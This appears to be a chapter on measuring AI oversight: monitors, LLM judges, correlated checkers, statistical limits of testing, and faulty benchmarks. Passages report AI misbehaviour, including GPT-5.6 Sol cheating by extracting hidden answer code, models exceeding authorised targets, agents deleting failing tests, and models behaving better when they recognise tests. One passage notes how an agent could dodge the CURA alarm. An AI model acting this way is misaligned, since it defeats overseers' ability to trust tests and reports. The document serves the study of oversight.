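Suppose the brain-scan tool gives the wrong reading on 50 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist reviews all the readings, corrects 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct readings.

| | Tool alone | Tool with radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that remain | 50 | 15 |
| Correct readings wrongly overridden | 0 | 95 |
| Total errors | 50 | 110 |

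The radiologist catches most of the errors and still more than doubles the total, because there are 19 correct readings for every wrong one. To reduce errors, the radiologist must remove more than they add:

catch rate × 50 > wrong-override rate × 950.

With a catch rate of 70%, the wrong-override rate must stay below 35 / 950, or about 3.7%. As with the appeals against grades, the overseer's likelihood ratio must exceed the number of correct outputs per wrong one. The ratio here is 7, but it would have to be more than 19.

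This condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. If the tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 readings, a radiologist with the same catch rate would have to override fewer than 0.7% of correct readings. Testing for such low rates takes many cases. Even for the 3.7% limit, and assuming the catch rate is known, the radiologist would have to accept about 80 correct readings in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that the radiologist's rate of overriding correct readings was below the limit.

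Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If leaving one of the tool's errors in place does three times as much harm as wrongly overriding a correct reading, the tool alone does 150 units of harm and the pair does 140, so adding the radiologist slightly reduces harm. The hospital could do better by having the radiologist send the 130 readings they disagree with to a second radiologist instead of overriding the tool. The tool would be wrong on only 35 of these, but the second radiologist would examine 130 scans instead of 1,000.

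### How people and AI do together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but there were too few results to rule out zero.

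The most important factor was who did better alone. When people did, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, adding people made it worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

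Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI has got it wrong. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations are most likely to adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 errors in every 100, and the AI and people together made 31.

There are some reasons to discount the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulty of overseeing AI, reports no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline is also slightly unfair to the team, since luck will sometimes have raised that score. Although people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, many of them were students or online workers, not trained overseers looking for rare faults.

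In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The agents found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The team checked the agents' work itself, on only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or office.

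Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. Without that measurement, the hotel-review experiment would look like a success, because people scored 69% with AI and 55% without it. A standard for human oversight should therefore require testing the AI alone, at least where someone can do so safely on past cases.

Should a standard also require synergy? Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by the condition

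team's error < the smaller of the person's error and the system's error.

Ferrario and colleagues object that a test for synergy, which checks whether a person and a system together do better than either alone, gives only a yes or a no. It doesn't measure how large the gain is, how much time and effort it takes, or how good the team is. A person who errs 40% of the time and a system that errs 35% of the time achieve synergy if together they err 30% of the time. A team that errs 2.5% of the time fails the test if its system alone would have erred 2% of the time, although most people would much rather depend on this second team. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past synergy as one indicator, within computational reliabilism, that a person and a system form a reliable process. That seems right, and a standard could limit the team's error rate and treat the comparison with the system alone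 as a reason to keep, change or drop the overseer.

### Automation bias

Overseers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before language models existed. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, psychologists see it mainly as a problem of attention, and the likely causes include tiredness, poor training, heavy workloads, confusing screens and not having to account for one's decisions. Telling overseers about the bias does not address most of these causes, so an employer might do more good by giving them fewer cases.

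A single mistake doesn't prove that an overseer has this bias, because they might have made the same mistake without the machine. To measure the bias, a tester needs to show overseers comparable cases with and without the machine's output. Suppose radiologists who read 100 difficult scans alone miss the bleeding in 15 of them, while radiologists who first see the tool's wrong verdict of "no bleeding" miss it in 40. The tool's verdict then accounts for about 25 of the misses.

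Where no one has run such a trial, Laux and Ruschemeier expect investigators to rely on experts who review the overseer's working conditions and records. Time stamps can help show that an overseer didn't read a file, for example if they approved forty pages after six seconds, but they can't show that an overseer who took twenty minutes did read it.

Overseers can also rely on a machine too little, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may cause this. The radiologist who raised the errors from 50 to 110 relied on the machine too little. Training that persuaded overseers to override more often would reduce automation bias but could leave more patients with the wrong reading, so a test of the training should count mistakes from relying on the machine too little as well as too much.

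### Rare faults and false alarms

A program can check every action an agent takes without tiring, and a tester can run it on thousands of cases overnight. But if bad actions are very rare, even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is bad, and a monitor flags 95% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged actions, or 8.7%, are actually bad.

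The monitor is still useful. Its likelihood ratio is 95, and a person who examines the 1,094 actions it flags, instead of all 100,000, will see nearly all the bad ones. But its false alarms rule out some uses. A company that let the monitor shut down the agent at every alarm would interrupt good work more than ten times for each bad action it stopped. Staff who find that eleven alarms in twelve are false may also stop taking them seriously.

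The monitor would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 good actions for half of its alarms to be right. Showing this takes a test on at least 3,000 good actions with no false alarms, which is easy to run on a program if someone can establish that all 3,000 were good.

### Whether a monitor checks the reasoning or the answer

Yeadon's team used mistakes that models had made by themselves rather than planted errors. They had three models write step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics problems, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists and AI systems then reviewed the solutions separately, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained an error. Even with experts, it was hard to establish whether a solution contained an error, and the two reviews agreed on this only 79.3% of the time.

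Eight models, including one of the three that had written the solutions, then acted as monitors. The table shows their results when they were not given the answers to the problems. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 4.3 |
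| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 1.1 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the most errors because it flagged almost everything. Fable 5 was by far the most informative. But nearly half of these solutions were flawed, and if only one in twenty had been, about half of Fable 5's flags would have been wrong.

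When the monitors had the correct answers, their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the catch rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a mistake along the way, the catch rate changed by −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3, so there is no sign that having the answer helped.

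To find out what the monitors were responding to, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of them the same flawed solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. Flagging was 66 points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and well below the level when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without an answer had correctly identified the first step that contained an error. In 98 of those, the same monitor passed the solution when given the false answer. Making correct answers appear wrong led monitors to reject sound solutions, usually by blaming a step in the middle of the working.

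So the monitors' verdicts on the reasoning depended heavily on something other than the reasoning. On the causal view, self-reports are open to the same objection. This dependence matters most when an agent gets an acceptable result in an unacceptable way, such as when a coding agent makes all the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. A program that only compared final answers with the key would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on these solutions, higher than any of the eight monitors achieved without the key, but it would have missed every such case. Testers should therefore give a monitor only the information it will have in use, and report its results separately for cases in which the outcome looks fine.

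### Correcting a judge's count

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to estimate how common something is, such as false claims in agents' reports. The share of reports the judge flags usually differs from the true share, but researchers can correct the estimate if they know the judge's sensitivity (its true-positive rate) and specificity (one minus its false-positive rate).

The judge flags some of the bad reports and some of the good ones, so

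flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of reports, the true rate of bad reports is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. The correction applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which of the flagged reports are bad.

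Researchers don't know the two error rates in advance, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample. For example, if the 0.95 came from 100 good reports, the true specificity could be from about 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected rate would then lie between about 1% and 13%, even if the other numbers were exact.

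*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, which means that the judge hardly distinguishes good reports from bad ones. With the judge in the example, a one-point error in the flagged share changes the corrected rate by 1.3 points. The judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested on agents' claims had a sensitivity of 0.41 and a specificity of 0.81, so the same error would change the rate by about 4.5 points.

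The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs from different reviewers into similar and not similar. GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.871 and specificity of 0.968 were measured on 164 pairs, and the correction is right only if those rates hold for all the others. It is riskier to measure a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reuse them for another model. If the second model writes more persuasively, the judge may miss more of its false claims, and the correction will make that model look more honest than it is. The labels should come from people, because the AI judges in Contreras's questionnaire study often disagreed with people about the same responses.

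### Checkers with the same blind spots

Adding a second checker seems an easy way to catch more errors. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But if both tend to miss the same errors, the second adds less. With a miss rate m and a correlation r between their misses,

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both. The second checker then catches two-fifths of the errors that the first one missed, instead of the four-fifths it would catch if their misses were independent.

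Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. A company that picks the two most accurate models as checkers may therefore get a pair that shares more mistakes than most pairs do.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

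effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For ten judges, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Ignoring the overlap can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better until they allowed for shared errors.

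The overlap was greater in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine judges from seven model families decided questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about two independent judges, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. This measurement is a good one because each question had labels from 100 people.

Using a different kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that they tended to be wrong on the same items. Some of this overlap may come from the human labels rather than the judges. If the labels follow an unwritten convention, every judge that applies the written rules will be marked wrong on the same items.

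Testing oversight in practice means measuring how much the checkers' mistakes overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share before relying on their agreement. The same test would work for a person and a program. A person who sees the program's verdict first may follow it, and this automation bias would lead the two to share mistakes even if their mistakes would otherwise have been quite different.

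### An alarm with a guarantee

The error rates so far are estimates, but in the work on desktop tasks, Kumar and colleagues built an alarm, CURA, with a mathematical guarantee about one of its error rates. It checks for signs of trouble, such as long pauses, repeated screens, unusual changes in the display and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's notes.

At each step, the alarm combines these signs into a score and updates a running total:

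new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + step score − 0.5).

The total grows when trouble persists and shrinks when the run looks normal. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long normal start can't hide later trouble. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

The guarantee comes from how the researchers choose that threshold. They set aside some successful runs that were not used to design the score. They start with a very high threshold and lower it in stages, testing each time whether the set-aside runs rule out a false-positive rate above a chosen ceiling, such as 10%. They keep the last threshold that passes. With 145 set-aside runs, for example, a threshold passes if no more than 8 of them set off the alarm. The researchers can then be 95% confident that the alarm will sound in at most 10% of successful runs of the same kind.

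| Guaranteed ceiling on false alarms | Observed false alarms | Failures detected | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With the 10% ceiling, the alarm's likelihood ratio is about 6.4, compared with 1.02 for the agent's own claim of success. An alarm raises the chance that a run will fail from 20% to about 61%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls only to about 13%.

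The guarantee doesn't cover detection, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. The 42.3% detection rate is an ordinary estimate from 71 failures, compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 54%, and it fell slightly when Kumar and colleagues tested on runs they had kept separate. To guarantee a detection rate in the same way, they would need a sample of failures that resembled future failures, but failures vary much more than successes.

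Detection also depended on how the agent failed. The alarm caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several programs, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but none of the failures on tasks involving the media player or document editing. In one document task, the agent's plan was wrong about the required style, but the agent carried it out smoothly, so there were no signs of struggle to detect. An agent trying to avoid the alarm could also keep its runs short and leave the telltale phrases out of its notes.

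Even the guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of run used to set the threshold. The rate tripled when a stronger model did the planning. The researchers say each such change requires a new threshold.

Within these limits, the alarm can help decide where to use more expensive oversight. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and called in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, only when the alarm sounded. It sounded in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks then succeeded. Having the stronger model plan all 70 from the start also led to 23 successes. But the stronger model did different work in the two arrangements, and no trial had it step in at random, so part of the benefit may come from stepping in partway through a task rather than from the alarm's timing. For failures that are quick and quiet, Kumar and colleagues recommend a separate check when the agent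 claims to have finished.

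## Whether rates measured in tests hold in use

Like CURA's guarantee, an error rate measured in a test may not hold in use. The test may have been too small to reveal rare errors, users' cases may differ from those tested, the scoring may be wrong, or the system may behave differently when it detects a test. Running more trials solves the first problem up to a point, but testers usually have to change what they measure to solve the others.

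### What a clean test shows

Suppose a coding agent reports "Bug fixed" on n separate jobs, and a tester confirms that all n reports are true. If the agent's real rate of false reports is p, the chance of a result this good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Lindsey's 100 control trials, it gave the limit of about 3% on the false-alarm rate.

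A test with a few errors can support the same claim, but it has to be longer.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 7,800 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 7.8 million |

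A tester who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs in simulation, gives the exact upper bound on the error rate as 1 − δ^(1/n), where n is the number of trials, all error-free, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With δ at 10%, 45 error-free trials are enough to claim an error rate below 5%.

The rule shows that a reported rate of zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Ten clean trials, meaning trials in which the model stayed within its target, would be good evidence of an improvement, because a model with a 48% rate would pass all ten only about once in 700 tries. But ten clean trials are also compatible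 with a rate as high as 26%. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound would be 0.1%.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no case of some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness also matters when checking agents' reports. If a judge that catches only 41% of unsupported claims, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's did, finds none in 3,000 reports, the upper bound is about 0.24%, not 0.1%.

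The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 300 jobs ten times each and the agent does much the same thing on every repeat, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 300 would, so the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

Sample size is not the difficulty for most of the self-reports that researchers have measured. A few dozen runs would have revealed the misleading reports in OverclaimBench. Showing that false reports have fallen below 1% takes a few hundred trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) plans tests of about that size to support the claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

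### Errors too rare to find by testing

Some errors are serious enough to matter even when they are very rare. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the working systems of outside organisations. At that rate, about one incident in 47,000 runs, a test of 3,000 runs would have about a 94% chance of finding none.

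Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

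Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts, one of which was to extrapolate from how a program improves as developers repair it. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

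The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testers can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

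They concluded that engineers were in "a terrible bind", because they wanted to use computers where lives depended on them but could not show by experiment that the computers were reliable enough.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

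t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 3,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 3,000 without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 27,000. An observer can justify more confidence only with other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual kinds weak. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of success by the same kind of reasoning, which is far too low for an aircraft. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may leave out something about the world.

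The best defence of measurement here is that many AI systems can build up a record much faster than flight controllers can. Butler and Finelli's figures show that testing time falls sharply for a system that makes few decisions and can be run quickly in tests. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 16 days instead of a million years. A company can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If people used the agent for a million jobs a day, three days without an error would put the upper bound on its error rate at one in a million jobs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that records from very large numbers of copies can demonstrate high reliability, and cite American telephone switches as an example.

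The errors are hard to find. Someone or something has to check those 3 million jobs, and a check that missed one error in every hundred thousand jobs could not show a rate of one in a million. Measuring the rate in use also comes too late to prevent an irreversible error.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a way to decide in advance whether a test is large enough. It compares the possibility that a model gives harmful answers at some rate with the possibility that it does so at half that rate. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides the odds by only 1.3. Even 100,000 answers with none harmful can't halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in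 100,000.

Testers can sometimes get more evidence from each trial by designing a better test. Suppose a skilled team can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its success rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

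When no feasible test is large enough to confirm a very low error rate, a company can add safeguards so that it doesn't need a rate that low. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear plants never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other safety mechanisms too. A company whose agent might wipe a database could keep backups that the agent can't reach. It would then need to show that it can restore the database, which is much easier to test than an error rate of one in a million.

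### When users bring different cases

A large test can still give the wrong rate for a particular user. For example, an agent's reports might be right on 95% of easy jobs and 70% of hard ones.

| Share of hard jobs | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, in the vendor's test | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% | 92.5% |
| 50%, at the customer's company | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% | 82.5% |

The agent is the same and the vendor measured correctly, but the customer gets more than twice the vendor's error rate. This is an example of the generality problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates limits on how likely an agent is to complete a risky task, warns that these limits depend on assumptions about carrying results from one setting to another, and that audits do not test these assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini similarly pointed out that an operating system's reliability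 differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a test in one environment to predict reliability in another.

When the only difference is the mix of cases, a customer can correct for it by reweighting:

accuracy in use = Σ (share of each kind of job in use × accuracy on that kind in the test).

The customer needs the vendor's accuracy for each kind of job and a count of its own jobs by kind. Counting is easy because it doesn't require knowing which reports are true. If half the jobs are hard, the customer can predict 82.5% accuracy before using the agent.

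Reweighting gives more influence to cases that may have been scarce in the test. If the vendor's 70% came from 100 hard jobs, the true accuracy on hard jobs could be between about 60% and 79%, and the customer's overall accuracy between about 78% and 87%. The rule of three also applies to each kind of job separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for groups of patients. If an agent passed 3,000 trials without an error but only 30 were long jobs, its error rate on long jobs could still be nearly 10%.

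Weighting the test results cannot provide a rate for a kind of job that was missing from the test. The categories may also be too broad, since the customer's hard jobs could be harder than the vendor's. As an agent improves, users may give it jobs they would previously have done themselves, so its accuracy in use could stay the same or fall while its test scores rise.

The customer can find such changes by continuing to check a random sample of jobs. Checking 200 reports a week would almost certainly reveal a drop from 92.5% to 82.5% within a week. Complaints are a poor substitute, because users report only the errors they notice. The sample need not be equal across all jobs, provided the customer weights the results afterwards. For example:

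| Kind of job | Jobs this month | Reports checked | False reports found | Estimated false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |
| Long or unusual | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 22 | 380 |

The estimated rate is 3.8%. Without the weights, it would be 11% (22 false reports out of 200). Checking a larger share of the unusual jobs gives a better estimate of the errors on them, and the weights keep this from inflating the overall rate.

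Developers can also make tests more like real use before they release a model. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes steps to protect users' privacy, replays their past conversations using a new model, and measures how often the new model misbehaves. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the tools so that the model doesn't act on real systems. OpenAI says the method has improved its risk estimates. But the conversations come from people using an older model, so the method can't show what users will ask once they discover what the new one can do.

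Users can therefore close most of this gap by continuing to measure after release. In the first weeks they rely on the vendor's figures, so they have good reason to start with jobs whose mistakes they can reverse.

### When the test marks answers wrongly

Running more trials can't correct a test that rejects right answers. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real projects. An agent has to fix a fault in a program, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

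OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. It covered 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
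- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One problem described a single mathematical fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A score above 83.6% could therefore mean that a model knew what the tests required. OpenAI found signs of this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled release notes that described the feature the hidden tests required. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's ID, the model reproduced details of the problem and its solution.

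Faulty tests would also distort the measured accuracy of self-reports. Suppose an agent fixes 450 bugs and reports "Bug fixed" only for those. If the tests reject 82 of these fixes, a researcher who relies on the tests will count 18% of the agent's reports as false, although all of them are true.

For the audit, OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find mainly tests that reject correct fixes. Tests that accept broken fixes would be more common among problems that models pass, so finding them would require checking a sample of passes too.

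OpenAI discovered the faults by running a model many times and examining its failures. The runs only showed which problems to examine, and engineers still had to judge what each description asked for and whether the tests matched it. A defender of measurement can point out that the runs helped, and that people don't give up measuring temperature when they find that a thermometer reads two degrees high. But the engineers' judgement is a different kind of evidence from a score, and it has to be repeated for new benchmarks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's problems were broken too.

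### How to score cheating

Even a test with sound problems needs a rule for agents that reach the right result by forbidden means. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

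| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that the longest tasks in the test take people about a day, so the two larger estimates also extrapolate far beyond them.

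How to count cheating depends on what the test is for. A company that wants a job done by permitted means should count cheating as failure, because it can't use the result. For measuring what the model is capable of, there is no good option. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the long tasks that mattered most.

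Every version also depends on detecting cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. Running the same tasks another thousand times would narrow the intervals but would not show which row to believe.

A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. It found 11 questions that a team of agents had answered by unintended means, blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

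METR could not settle the question by choosing a rule, so it considered other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI systems' abilities. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it rests on METR's judgement about how the evidence fits together, and it has no measured error rate.

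### When a system recognises the test

If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured error rate will be lower than its error rate in ordinary use. Developers now report on this problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Anthropic calls this verbalised evaluation awareness and found significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related measure of reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Both methods work only if the model writes these thoughts down.

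Another method is to find the model's suspicion that it is being tested in its internal activity and suppress it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from this method. The model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, and other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse in real settings than in tests. But suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, in which case the suspicion would help it resist misuse in real settings too. Suppression also reduced the model's written statements that it was being tested more than it reduced its unstated awareness.

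Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without an error, but recognises some of them as tests. A cautious tester discards those and applies the rule of three to the rest.

| Share of trials recognised | Trials left | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 60% | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |

If a model recognises that it is being tested in 30% of trials, this does little damage as long as the tester can reliably detect it. But if the model mentions its suspicion only half the time, a tester who finds it in 30% of trials should use the 60% row, and cannot tell which of the remaining trials to discard. A model is also more likely to recognise a test when the scene contains an obvious temptation, so the trials left after discarding may be the ones least likely to cause an error.

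Testers could instead compare error rates between trials the model recognised as tests and trials it didn't, but this is hard when errors are rare. Suppose a model makes six errors in 3,000 trials, all among the 2,100 it didn't recognise. Even if recognition made no difference, all six would fall in that group about 12% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that recognition prevents errors.

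Training can weaken a test in much the same way. If a developer trains a model until it stops making false reports on certain tasks, a clean result on those tasks may show only that the model has learned them. Testers need tasks that were not used to train the model or to choose between its versions. OpenAI revised Astra's system card to explain which tests it had built after training. The revised card also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

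Testing a model on new tasks gives a better estimate of its behaviour in use only if what the model learned was narrow, such as behaving well on familiar tasks alone. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that misbehaves only when it expects no one to notice would pass the same tests as one that has stopped misbehaving, so a pass would not help tell them apart (its likelihood ratio would be 1).

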